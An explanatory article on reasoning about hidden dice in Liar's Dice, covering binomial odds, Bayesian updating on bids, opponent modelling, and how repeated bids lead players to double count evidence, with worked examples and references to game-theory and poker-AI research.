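# Reasoning about other players' hidden dice and beliefs in Liar's Dice

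## The game and the odds before anyone bids

Liar's Dice is a family of bluffing games for two or more players. Each player rolls a set of dice in secret, and the players take turns bidding on how many of all the dice in play show a particular face. Nobody sees enough dice to be sure, so players judge each bid by the odds on the hidden dice and by what the bidding suggests about them. South Americans play a version called Dudo (Spanish for "I doubt") or Perudo. Boros and Kallós (2014), in *Bluffing computer?*, repeat the tradition that the Inca emperor Atahualpa taught the game to his captor Francisco Pizarro in 1532. The folk-history post *Liar's Dice* (2014) finds no evidence for that story and good reason to doubt it.

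### The rules

Each player rolls five six-sided dice under a cup and looks at them. One player opens with a bid such as "four threes", a claim that at least four of the dice under all the cups combined show a three. The next player must raise or challenge. To raise, a player must bid more dice of any face, or the same number of a higher face, so "five twos" and "four fives" both beat "four threes". A challenge ends the round, and everyone lifts their cups and counts. If the bid was true, the challenger loses a die; otherwise, the bidder loses one. The players then roll their remaining dice and start a new round. The last player with any dice wins.

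As van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues observe in *On the Logic of Lying*, the rules allow any bid, true or false, and because everyone at the table knows this, a false bid is a kind of fair play. A challenge settles whether there are enough dice to meet the bid, not whether the bidder was honest.

These rules vary between groups. Many make ones wild, so that a one counts as whatever face the bid names. The Perudo rules in Boros and Kallós do this, and they also let a player switch to bidding on ones at half the previous number, rounded up. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a two-player research version in which the highest face is wild. Burcsi and Nagy (2014), in *Endgame Strategies and Simulation Results for the Liar's Dice Game*, make sixes wild and match the penalty to the size of the error. A bidder who is three dice short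 loses three dice, and if the bid is exactly right, everyone except the bidder loses one. The order of bids also varies. Skeleton Code Machine's *Dice Week Day 2* lists a variant that lets a player drop back to a small number of dice by naming a higher face.

The wild face affects the odds most, because it doubles the chance that a die counts towards a bid, from one in six to one in three. In the worked examples, Ben, Ana and Cleo take turns in that order, with five dice each. They play without wilds unless otherwise stated.

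### The odds from one's own dice

Suppose a player cannot see n dice and wants to know the chance that at least q of them show a given face. Each die shows it with probability 1/6, independently of the rest, so the number that do follows the binomial distribution:

P(at least q of n) = Σ C(n, k) · (1/6)^k · (5/6)^(n−k), summed over k from q to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n dice show the face. The product of the two powers is the chance that those k dice show it and the others do not. When ones are wild, 1/3 and 2/3 replace 1/6 and 5/6 for a bid on any other face.

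CSIRO's *liars dice*, an activity page from Australia's national science agency, suggests a shortcut for estimating during play, which is to divide the unseen dice into groups of six and expect one die showing the wanted face in each group. If three opponents have fifteen dice between them, that makes two groups with three left over, so they probably have at least two twos. The formula gives a 74% chance of this.

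To judge a bid, a player subtracts her own matching dice from it and works out the chance that the unseen dice supply the rest. If Ana holds four threes and hears "six threes", the bid is true if the ten dice she cannot see include at least two more. The chance that they include none is (5/6)^10, or 16.2%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 · (1/6) · (5/6)^9, or 32.3%, so the bid has a 51.5% chance of being true. For an observer who had seen no dice, the bid would require at least six threes among all fifteen, and the chance of that is 2.7%.

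| Matching dice in hand | Needed from ten unseen dice | Chance "six threes" is true, no wilds | Chance with ones wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.0% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 22.5% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 83.8% | 98.3% |

(In the last column a one in the hand is a matching die.)

A player's roll doesn't affect anyone else's, though beginners often suppose it does. CSIRO's page warns against thinking that a player who rolls five twos has used up the twos, or that the other players rolled extra sixes to make up for a player who has none. Ana's four threes reduce the number of threes she needs from the ten unseen dice, but they don't change the odds on those dice.

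A player's hand can still change the odds a lot in a bigger game. An exercise in the course text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) has six players, thirty dice and wild ones. A player holding three twos and a one is thinking of bidding "thirteen twos", and the student must decide whether the odds are still 80% against. They are lower, because the player already has four matching dice and needs only nine more from the other twenty-five. This raises the bid's chance of being true from 17%, calculated over all thirty dice, to 46%.

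### Challenge or raise

A player facing a bid must challenge or raise, even if neither option is attractive. The basic rule is to challenge when the last bid is more likely to be false than the best available raise is to win. Burcsi and Nagy built their simulated players around this comparison. Each player uses its own hand to calculate the probability that the previous bid is false, finds the raise most likely to be true, and compares the two probabilities.

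Suppose Ana holds four threes and a five, and Ben has just bid "six threes". His bid is false with probability 48%. Her best raise is "seven threes", which needs three more threes among the unseen dice and is true 22% of the time. "Six fives" would need five more fives and is very unlikely to be true. So she should challenge, even though she thinks Ben's bid is slightly more likely to be true than false. If Ben had bid only "five threes", raising would have been better, since that bid is false only 16% of the time and a raise to "six threes" is true 52% of the time.

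This simplifies the game by using the chance that a raise is true as a stand-in for the chance that it wins. The two can differ because a false raise does no harm if the next player raises again. Burcsi and Nagy state that they assume nothing about how likely the next player is to challenge. To do better, a player needs some idea of how the others behave, which game theory has terms to describe.

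### Hidden information, strategies and best responses

Liar's Dice, unlike chess, is a game of hidden information, meaning that each player knows something relevant that the others do not. At any turn, a player knows their own dice and the bids so far. All the situations that the player cannot tell apart using that knowledge form an information set.

Even tiny versions of the game have many possible combinations of a player's own roll and the bidding history. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) counts about 1,024 for two players with one four-sided die each. Two dice and four faces allow eight bids. Since bids must rise, the set of bids made determines their order, so there are 2^8 = 256 histories, which are multiplied by the four possible rolls of one's own die. Two players with five ordinary dice each have sixty possible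 bids and 252 distinguishable hands, which gives 252 · 2^60, or about 290 quintillion. Neller and Hnath (2012), in *Approximating Optimal Dudo Play with Fixed-Strategy Iteration Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, report a total just over that for the full two-player game.

A strategy is a plan for what to do at every one of those information sets. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, distinguish a pure strategy, in which a player always chooses the same action, from a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses among several at random with set probabilities. A player who bluffs with a randomly chosen one in five bad hands is using a mixed strategy.

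A best response is the strategy that does best on average against given strategies of the other players. Neller and Lanctot illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper wins 40% of those games and loses 30%, while rock breaks even and scissors loses more often than it wins. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, though this would do badly against an opponent who noticed and adapted. Strategies that are all best responses to one another form an equilibrium.

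Suppose Ana expects Cleo, who plays next, to challenge a raise to "seven threes" with probability c. Counting only the next move, Ana loses a die 52% of the time if she challenges Ben. If she raises, she loses one when Cleo challenges and the bid is false, which happens with probability 0.78c if Cleo's decision doesn't depend on her dice. The two risks are equal when c is about two thirds, so raising is safer if Cleo challenges less often than that. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because Cleo is more likely to challenge when she has no threes, which is also when the raise tends to be false. The calculation also leaves out Ana's later risk, since the bidding may come back to her.

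In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero, so one player can gain only if another loses. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its two-player version of Liar's Dice this way, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Two players in such a game have no shared interest in accurate information. A bid that helps the listener judge the dice better hurts the bidder, who would avoid giving that help if possible.

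### What the bidder has seen

The 52% that Ana gives to "six threes" uses every die she can see. Ben, however, looked at five of the other ten before he spoke. Splitting her figure according to what he might hold shows how much this matters:

| Threes in Ben's hand | Chance before he bids | Chance "six threes" is true, given Ana's four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| One | 40% | 60% |
| Two or more | 20% | 100% |

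The middle column is Ana's prior, the probability of each possible hidden hand before any bid. Weighting the right-hand column by these probabilities gives 52% again. The binomial figure is therefore an average over Ben's possible hands, and Ana can use it unchanged only if his bid is unrelated to his dice, as it would be if he bid without looking. If he bids "six threes" only when he has two or more of them, the bid is certain to be true and her best response is never to challenge it. If he makes that bid only when he has no threes, it is true one time in five.

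With two threes in his hand, Ben needs four more from the ten dice he cannot see, so he gives his bid a 7% chance. Ana, who holds four threes, gives it 52%. The bid is true, because her four and his two make six. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues follow Augustine in treating a lie as something the speaker believes to be false and says in order to deceive. Augustine allowed that a person could lie while saying something true, which is more or less what Ben has done.

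The same course text works backwards from a bid to a hand. A player in the thirty-dice game who bids "thirteen twos" without bluffing expects about eight from the other players' twenty-five dice, and so should be holding five. With ones wild, the chance of rolling five dice that all count as twos is 1 in 243. The bidder could have rolled them, but is more likely to be bluffing or to have taken earlier bids of "eleven twos" and "twelve twos" as evidence about other players' dice. In the exercise, students assign each player a probability of bluffing before they work out the odds.

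Boros and Kallós compared a program that judged bids by expected values with one that also inferred the dice behind the opening bids. In a test of 100,000 rounds, the second program won about six times as many as the first. Part of that gap arose because the simpler program had no bluffing strategy and its bids were easy to read. Burcsi and Nagy, whose players judge every bid from their own hand alone, suggest further work on whether someone who calls a large number of fives really has a hand full of them.

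After Ben bids "six threes", Ana has to update the 40, 40 and 20 percent chances in the middle column of the table. She estimates how often he would make that bid with each of those hands, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new chances.

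## How one bid changes the odds on hidden dice

To update her odds on Ben's dice, Ana applies Bayes' rule to each hand he might hold:

chance of the hand after the bid ∝ chance of the hand before the bid × chance that he makes this bid with that hand

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Ana works out the product for every possible hand, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the results add up to 1. The first factor is the prior, which follows from the dice. The second is the bid model, which is an assumption about Ben. Neither the rules of the game nor probability theory determines this assumption, so two players with the same dice can hear the same bid and reach different odds without either making a mistake.

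### "Three fours"

Take a round between Ana and Ben alone, with five dice each. Ana has one four, two fives, a two and a three. Ben opens with "three fours", which is true if he holds at least two fours. Suppose he would make this bid 5% of the time with no fours, 15% with one, 50% with two, 80% with three, and always with four or five. The figures are only an illustration, but they describe a recognisable player, who usually has some fours when he bids on them and bluffs now and then. (With five fours he would probably bid higher, but that hand is too rare to matter.)

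| Fours in Ben's hand | Chance before the bid | Chance he makes the bid | Product | Chance after the bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .402 | .05 | .0201 | .106 |
| 1 | .402 | .15 | .0603 | .318 |
| 2 | .161 | .50 | .0804 | .423 |
| 3 | .032 | .80 | .0257 | .136 |
| 4 | .003 | 1 | .0032 | .017 |
| 5 | .0001 | 1 | .0001 | .001 |

The products add up to 0.19, so Ana should expect this opening from Ben about one time in five. Dividing each product by that total gives her posterior, shown in the last column. The expected number of fours in Ben's hand rises from 0.83 to 1.64, and the chance that the bid is true rises from 20% to 58%.

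Taking Ben's bid into account reverses her decision. Her best raise is "three fives", which needs one five from Ben. Going by the dice alone, a challenge would win 80% of the time and "three fives" would be true 60% of the time, so she should challenge. Given his bid, a challenge wins only 42% of the time and "three fives" is true 52% of the time, so she should raise.

She needs the pair of fives for this. If she had one four and no pair, her best raise would be "four fours", which is true 15% of the time, so she should still challenge a bid she thinks is probably true. In Coup, a card game in which players claim to hold hidden role cards, a player who doubts a claim can, by contrast, let it pass. For such games, *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) gives the rule that a player should challenge when the chance that the claim is true is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain from a correct challenge and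 L is the loss from a wrong one. If G and L are equal, the cut-off is one half. In Liar's Dice, the cut-off also depends on how good the best raise is.

### Other assumptions about Ben

Ana's dice and Ben's words stay the same in every row of the next table. Only the bid model changes.

| Ben's bidding | Chance of the bid with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fours | Expected fours | "Three fours" true | "Three fives" true | Ana's better move |
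|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional bluffer | .05, .15, .5, .8, 1, 1 | 1.64 | 58% | 52% | Raise |
| Always honest | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.20 | 100% | 46% | Raise |
| Unrelated to his hand | The same for every hand | 0.83 | 20% | 60% | Challenge |
| Habitual bluffer | .6, .6, .7, .8, 1, 1 | 0.89 | 23% | 59% | Challenge |

The table assumes Ben is honest, meaning he bids "three fours" whenever he thinks the bid is more likely true than false. He need not hold three fours himself, because a bid covers all the dice. If he has two fours, he needs at least one more from Ana's five dice, which has a 60% chance. With only one four, he needs at least two more, which has a 20% chance, so he doesn't make the bid.

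An honest bid can still be false. Ana can be certain that this one is true only because she holds a four. If she had none, Ben would need at least three fours, and an honest bid of "three fours" would be true only 18% of the time.

If Ben's bid is unrelated to his hand, the second factor is the same for every hand and cancels when Ana divides by the total, so the binomial odds don't change. The habitual bluffer's bids are close to this case. A bid can even make its own claim less likely. If Ben were twice as likely to say "three fours" with no fours as with any other hand, the chance that the bid was true would fall from 20% to 14%. A listener unsure which row applies might move only part of the way from 20% towards the figure for an honest bidder, by a fraction called a trust weight.

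### What makes a bid informative

A bid is informative to the extent that the bidder makes it more often with some hands than others, regardless of how often he makes it overall. For example, halving all six of the occasional bluffer's figures would not change Ana's posterior.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows this more directly:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

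The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of the same evidence if the claim is false. A University of Dundee teaching page, *3.14 Coin guess using Bayes’ rule*, applies it to a game in which one player looks at two coins and reveals that they are not both tails. This is certain if the first coin is heads and has a 50% chance if it is tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which changes even odds on the first coin to 2 to 1 in favour of heads.

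Ana can divide the bidder's possible hands into those with at least two fours and those with fewer. The occasional bluffer says "three fours" with 56% of the first group and 10% of the second, a ratio of 5.6. Before the bid, the odds in favour of it being true were about 1 to 4, and multiplying by 5.6 raises them to about 1.4 to 1. Huynh's Coup advisor uses almost the same ratio, about 5.7, based on the assumption that players claim a role about 85% of the time when they hold it and 15% when they don't. Huynh lowers the ratio to 4.5 for a claim that either of two roles would support, since such a claim is weaker evidence for either one.

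The 10% is Ben's bluff rate, which is how often he makes this bid when his dice don't support it. If the rate were above about 16%, with the rest of the model unchanged, Ana should go back to challenging. A player would struggle to tell 10% from 16% by watching. Even after a hundred hands in which Ben's dice didn't support the bid, an observed bluff rate of 10% would have a standard error of three percentage points.

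### The faces he did not name

Ben's bid also changes the odds on the other faces. Each extra four in his hand leaves one fewer die that could show another face, so the expected number of fives he holds falls from 0.83 to 0.67. This lowered the chance that "three fives" was true from 60% to 52% in the worked example.

The effect is larger if Ben chose fours over the other faces. Suppose he always opens with the face he has most of, picking at random if there is a tie. He then holds an average of 2.14 dice of the named face and 0.57 of each other face. He has at least two of the named face 91% of the time, because he lacks a pair only when all five dice are different. His choice of face alone would then be enough for Ana to believe "three fours".

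Bridge bidding shows a similar pattern. Partners bid partly to describe their cards to each other. Players measure a hand's strength in points for high cards, and an average hand has 2.5 points in each suit. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) reports the conventions that a program developed for itself. When the program opened with one spade, its hand averaged 4.5 points in spades and between 2.1 and 2.3 in each other suit. When it passed, its hand averaged only 5.4 points in total, so passing was informative too. The partner's estimates after each opening were within about 0.1 of the true averages for every suit. Bridge partners want to be understood, though, while Ben would rather mislead Ana about his fours if he could do so without losing much.

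### Opening bids and forced raises

The bid model is different for later bids because only the opening bidder can choose any bid. If Ana had opened with "three threes", Ben's smallest raise would be "three fours". He might well bid that with no fours, just because he didn't want to challenge.

Suppose that in this position he says "three fours" with probability .3, .4, .6, .8, 1 and 1 when he has zero, one, two, three, four and five fours. The likelihood ratio falls from 5.6 to 1.8, and the chance that the bid is true is 31% instead of 58%. His raise is also evidence about threes, since he would have been more likely to challenge "three threes" if he had none. If he jumped to "five fours" when "three fours" would have been enough, it would be harder to explain the size of the jump by his need to say something.

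Boros and Kallós built this distinction into one of their Perudo programs. The program infers an opening bidder's dice from the bid itself, but compares every later bid with the one before it. A whole sequence of raises is harder to interpret, because each bidder has heard the earlier bids.

### Uncertain hands and uncertain strategies

So far Ana has known Ben's bid model and has only had to work out his hand. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which players really would know each other's models. Each player is dealt one of 52 cards, which only a referee sees. On their turn, players announce how likely they are to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities announced for the actual card. Everyone can then apply Bayes' rule exactly.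 This game is strategically the same as ordinary play if all players know each other's strategies, but human opponents don't announce theirs.

A player who treats a guess about an opponent's strategy as fact can be exploited. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. In equilibrium, each player plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. A program that calculates 40.01% for rock and 39.99% for paper, and assumes the opponent plays exactly that way, can end up playing paper every time. An opponent who foresees this plays scissors and wins every game.

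Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, deal with the problem in poker by treating the opponent's strategy as a second unknown, separate from the cards. A strategy in their model lists the probability of every action at every information set, which amounts to a full set of bid models. They begin with a prior over strategies and update it after each hand:

chance of a strategy after the record ∝ chance of it before × chance of each recorded hand under that strategy

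If the opponent's cards are shown at the end of a hand, that hand's contribution is the product of the probabilities the strategy gives to the opponent's actions with those cards. If somebody folds, the cards stay hidden, and the contribution is the sum of that product over every set of cards the opponent might have held.

Ana can do the same on a small scale. Suppose she thinks Ben is equally likely to be the occasional bluffer or the habitual bluffer from the table. The chance that "three fours" is true is 58% if he is the occasional bluffer and 23% if he is the habitual one. A habitual bluffer makes this bid 62% of the time and an occasional one 19%, so hearing it raises the chance that Ben is a habitual bluffer from 50% to 77%. Weighting the two cases by these new odds gives a 31% chance that the bid is true, rather than the 40% from a simple average, so she should challenge.

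When the players lift their cups, she updates again using his hand. If he has no fours, a habitual bluffer would have made the bid 60% of the time and the other kind of player 5% of the time, so she should be 92% sure that he is a habitual bluffer. If he has three fours, both kinds of player would have made the bid 80% of the time, and she is back to 50%. Winning with a hand that supports his bid does little to improve Ben's reputation, because bluffers also make good bids with good hands.

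### Learning how someone bids

Learning how an opponent bids is easier in Liar's Dice than learning how one bets in poker, because every round ends with all the dice on view. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that simple counting is enough when players see the private information after each round. To show how hidden information slows learning, they use a game in which the opponent gets a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. The observer's prior is equivalent to having seen four big bets in thirteen hands with a jack, or 30.8%, and ten in thirteen with a king. The opponent then bets big. If the card is revealed to be a jack, the estimated chance of a big bet with a jack rises to 35.7%. If the card stays hidden, the estimate rises only to 32.2%, because the opponent more likely had a king.

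Poker players also see a skewed sample. The program in *Bayesian Poker* (2013) keeps a table of how often its opponent bets with each type of hand, but it can update the table only when the cards are shown, and its designers expected this to bias the figures. Southey and colleagues found a worse problem in Vexbot, a program that relied on observed frequencies. It could start predicting that its opponent always had a winning hand, begin folding, and never again see the cards that would have corrected the prediction. In Liar's Dice, a player who stops challenging still sees the dice whenever someone else challenges.

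Southey and colleagues tested their method over matches of 200 hands. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card research version of poker, it clearly won more than Vexbot against opponents drawn at random from its own prior, which they acknowledge is the most favorable test possible. In full Texas hold'em, the two did about equally well. That game is so large that a player almost never meets the same situation twice, so the prior has to connect situations. An expert therefore reduced each strategy to ten numbers, including how often the player bluffs. Ana will rarely hear Ben make the same bid with the same hand twice, so she needs a similar shortcut, such as learning about his bluffing in general.

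The method also considered only 1,000 strategies, sampled from the prior before play began. In matches against an equilibrium player, one of them dominated the posterior within 20 hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, proves that such certainty can be wrong no matter how many hands are observed, even if a mix of the sampled strategies would match the opponent exactly. Suppose Ben bluffs with 25% of his weak hands and Ana considers only two possibilities, 10% and 60%. With enough evidence, she will become nearly certain of 10% because it fits the record better, and she will keep raising when she should challenge. Ganzfried proposes searching over all strategies instead of a limited set.

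Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, keep the list but let the opponent mix the strategies on it. In simplified poker and a negotiation game, their method learned quickly when some mixture matched the opponent, but when none did, it was no better than assuming that the opponent acted at random. They also show that the learner needn't distinguish between two strategies that would produce the same observations however the learner played, because the same responses are best against both.

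A fixed list of likelihood ratios does not adapt to different opponents. Huynh's Coup advisor, which uses the same ratios for every opponent, scored 0.56 for spotting false claims against aggressive players and 0.28 against mostly honest ones. The score rewards catching bluffs and penalises false alarms. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since honest players offer few bluffs to catch. But of 2,670 challenged claims, the advisor wrongly favoured a challenge in 942 cases and wrongly advised against one in 96, so it recommended challenges far too often for the players it faced.

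A player with more opponents needs more models. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, keep a separate model for each opponent in each seat, which makes six in three-player poker. Their program won more than exact equilibrium strategies did against a varied field. Seats matter in Liar's Dice too, because Ana needs one model of Ben for when he opens the bidding and another for when he answers Cleo. Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout, though they call this unrealistic. If Ben notices that Ana has started to believe his bids on fours, he has a reason to make them more often when he doesn't have the dice.

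## Several bids in a row: counting the same evidence twice

A round usually runs to several bids, and a listener can update after each one. The posterior after the first bid becomes the prior for the second:

chance of the hands after the second bid ∝ chance after the first bid × chance of the second bid, given the hands and the first bid

*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) applies the same rule to a pursuit in which each robot revises its beliefs about the others' hidden characteristics after every move.

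The formula includes "and the first bid" because the second bidder has heard it and may be relying on it. Leaving those words out makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Huynh's Coup advisor, for example, multiplies the odds by about 5.7 when a player claims a role. With five roles, one claim raises the chance that the player holds the role from 20% to 59%. Multiplying by 5.7 again for a second claim would raise it to 89%. But a player who bluffed the first time has an obvious reason to repeat the claim, so the second claim is much weaker evidence than the first.

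### Three players bidding on fives

Suppose Ben, Ana and Cleo bid honestly on fives, which here means that each works out the expected number of fives under all three cups and bids that number rounded down. Each knows the others do this.

Ben holds two fives and expects another 1.67 from the ten dice he can't see. That makes 3.67, so he opens with "three fives". Under this rule an opening bid is always one more than the number of fives in the bidder's hand, so the others know that he has two. Ana also holds two, and Cleo has none. Ana adds Ben's two and the 0.83 she expects from Cleo's dice to her own two, gets 4.83, and bids "four fives".

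If Cleo reads Ana's bid as though it were an opening bid, she subtracts one and credits Ana with three fives. She then adds Ben's two to get five, forgetting that Ana had already included them in her bid of four. There are only four fives, so if Cleo raises to "five fives" and Ben challenges, she loses a die.

If she had read the bid correctly, she would have known that "four fives" was exactly right. Challenging it and raising on fives are then both bad moves, so she needs to bid another face. If she has three sixes, she can bid "four sixes", which is true if at least one of Ben's and Ana's six dice that aren't fives is a six. There is a 74% chance of that.

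However, Ben might not challenge "five fives". If he assumes that Cleo has read the earlier bids correctly, he will conclude that she holds a five and believe her false bid.

The number of fives that Ana needs for "four fives" depends on how Ben opened:

| Ben's opening | Fives Ben holds | Fives Ana holds | Correct total for Ben and Ana | Total if Cleo reads Ana's bid as an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
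| "One five" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| "Two fives" | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "Three fives" | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Cleo overestimates only in the last row, where Ben has clearly more fives than the average of 0.83 for five dice. She counts his surplus over that average twice. Players tend to have a surplus of the face they open with. A player who always names his most common face holds 2.14 of it on average, a surplus of 1.3. Adding up successive bids on the same face will therefore usually overstate the total.

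The correct total is four in every row, so Cleo doesn't need Ben's bid. She can take Ana's bid and add her own fives, because Ana has already taken Ben's bid into account.

In a bigger game, earlier bids can be most of the reason for a later one. In the thirty-dice exercise in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, where ones are wild, a player who ignores the other bids would need a 1-in-243 hand to bid "thirteen twos". But suppose the two players before him bid "eleven twos" and "twelve twos", and he credits them with five twos between them. He expects another five from the remaining fifteen dice, so he needs at least three of his own, which he will have in 21% of hands.

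### How one bluff spreads

Suppose Ben has no fives but opens with "three fives". Ana has two, believes him, and bids "four fives". Cleo has one this time. She reads Ana's bid correctly, counts two for Ben, two for Ana and one for herself, and bids "five fives". There are only three fives. Ana and Cleo both bid honestly and added correctly, but Cleo's total includes the two fives that Ben invented. The turn then comes back to Ben, who can challenge without risk.

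Some caution might not have helped Ana. Suppose Ben always makes this bid when he has two fives, makes it 10% of the time when he has none, and never makes it otherwise. Ana should then be 80% sure that he has two. This lowers her expected total from 4.83 to 4.43, and she still bids "four fives".

Cleo should also be 80% sure about Ben. Ana's bid should not make her any surer, because Ana hasn't seen Ben's dice and would have made the same bid whatever he held. Two players have now bid on fives, but only Ben's bid is evidence about his hand. "Five fives" is still a good bid for Cleo, since it has an 80% chance of being true, though one time in five Ben is bluffing and she loses a die.

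### Information cascades

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who learn by watching each other's choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to copy those who went before, whatever that person privately knows.

In their model, applied to a choice between two restaurants, each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one. Diners arrive one at a time, each with a private tip that is right with probability p, and can see where earlier diners went but not what tips they had. The first diner follows her tip. The second goes to the same place if his tip agrees and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both chose A, the third diner should go there even if her tip favours B, because the evidence from two choices outweighs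 one tip. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her tip, so the fourth diner and everyone after are in the same position as she was.

If each tip is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd settles on the better restaurant is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When tips are right 70% of the time, the crowd is right 75% of the time, however many diners there are, so hundreds of tips are only slightly more reliable than one.

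Liar's Dice players also see each other's actions but not the information behind them, and an early bid can influence all the later ones. The closest equivalent to a cascade is a raise that a player would make with any hand, just to avoid challenging. But a bid usually reveals more than a choice between two restaurants does. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that cascades don't form when people's actions always vary with their private information, since those who act later can then work out that information. In the fives example, each bid revealed exactly how many fives the bidder had, so Cleo had all the information she needed but misread it.

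### Naive herding

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models people who make Cleo's mistake. These naive herders assume that everyone before them acted on private information alone. If a hundred diners in a row choose restaurant A, a naive observer counts a hundred private tips in its favour, when a rational one would infer no more than two.

The error grows quickly when everyone makes it. The third person counts the first person's information twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. In Liar's Dice, the information counted repeatedly is the opener's surplus, which is 1.17 if he has two fives. If the bidders are naive and otherwise hold average hands, the third player would overestimate the total by about 1.2 fives, the fourth by 3.5 and the fifth by 8.2, though somebody would surely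 challenge before then.

Eyster and Rabin simulated a version in which each action fully reveals the person's beliefs, so rational people would always reach the truth eventually. Naive herders became completely confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. But Eyster and Rabin note that even naive people don't double count if they can see only the person immediately before them. Cleo's shortcut of using only Ana's bid works for the same reason.

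Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic to expect people to allow fully for this repetition in everyday life. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) tested whether students could do it in a game rather like Liar's Dice, where the answer was a sum of private numbers. Each number was the difference between heads and tails in 100 coin flips. Players took turns announcing their estimate of the sum of all the numbers so far, including their own, and earned more the closer they were. Since everyone wanted to be accurate, a player only had to add their own number to the last announcement.

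About 75% of the announcements followed this rule. But from the fourth turn on, only 17% were exactly right, because earlier errors carried forward. When players missed, they erred toward double counting 72% of the time. In one game, several players added up all the previous announcements and the figures passed 1,800, although the true sums would rarely have been above 100 or below −100. On average, players still earned more than they would have by ignoring each other.

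Players did much worse when four of them announced at the same time in each round. Every second-round announcement should then include all four first-round numbers, so a third-round player must add up the second-round announcements and subtract three times the first-round total. About 35% of third-round announcements followed this rule. Later rounds require more complicated arithmetic, and only about 10% of announcements in those rounds were correct. Over the whole game, players earned £14.93 on average, less than the £18.32 they would have earned by reporting only their own numbers. In one game, the correct final answers lay between −30 and −2, but three of the four players announced −1,654, −1,732 and −2,046, the last from a player who had calculated perfectly on the assumption that everyone else had too.

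Liar's Dice players bid one at a time, so they can use the simpler rule. But they also have to deal with rounded numbers, changes of face and lies.

### Opponents and fellow diners

The diners have no reason to mislead the people who come after them because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their 1992 paper, nobody's payoff depends on what later people do. In Liar's Dice, a bidder may want the next player to believe something false, because that player decides whether to challenge. The diner model can explain how honest players pass on Ben's bluff, but it can't explain why he bluffed.

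A false belief is also harder to sustain in Liar's Dice than among diners, who can copy each other indefinitely and stay at the wrong restaurant. Liar's Dice players have to raise each time, and the challenge that ends the round reveals all the dice. Another difference is that diners have tips about the same restaurants, so one person's tip can confirm another's, whereas Ana's dice add to the total without confirming anything about Ben's.

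### What Cleo thinks Ana thinks

Cleo's correct reading of "four fives" assumes that Ana believed Ben. If Ana had ignored him, she would have needed three fives to make that bid, and Cleo's total of five would have been right. So Cleo has to consider both what Ben holds and what Ana thinks he holds.

Suppose she thinks Ana was equally likely to believe Ben or ignore him. A hand is five times as likely to contain exactly two fives as exactly three, so after "four fives" the odds are 5 to 1 that Ana believed him. If Ben was honest, "five fives" is therefore true only one time in six.

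People can also overestimate how much others are copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by the economist J. Aislinn Bohren in which only some people have seen earlier choices. People can become certain of the wrong answer if they greatly underestimate how many have seen those choices, while their beliefs never settle if they greatly overestimate it.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, separate what all the players know from what each knows privately. In Liar's Dice, everyone knows the bids and how many dice each player has. If they also agree on a bid model, they can all make the same public estimate. After "four fives", a spectator could credit Ben and Ana with two fives each and Cleo with 0.83, for a total of 4.83. Each player then replaces the public estimate for their own hand with the number of fives they actually have.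 Cleo has none, so she replaces 0.83 with zero and gets four. In the bluffing example, the public total after Cleo's bid is five, but Ben has neither of the two fives credited to him, so he knows that there are three.

With more players, tracking every combination of hands soon becomes impractical. Five dice can make 252 distinguishable hands, so five opponents have about a trillion combinations. If each bid depends only on the bidder's own dice and the earlier bids, a listener can keep a separate list of 252 probabilities for each opponent, or 1,260 in all. But Cleo may also need to track how much Ana believes Ben, and a fourth player would have to consider how much each of those three believes the others.

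The bid model is a bigger problem because it needs a probability for each bid, given each hand and each possible sequence of earlier bids. With five dice each, three players have 90 possible bids and 2^90 possible sequences, about a billion times as many sequences as two players have.

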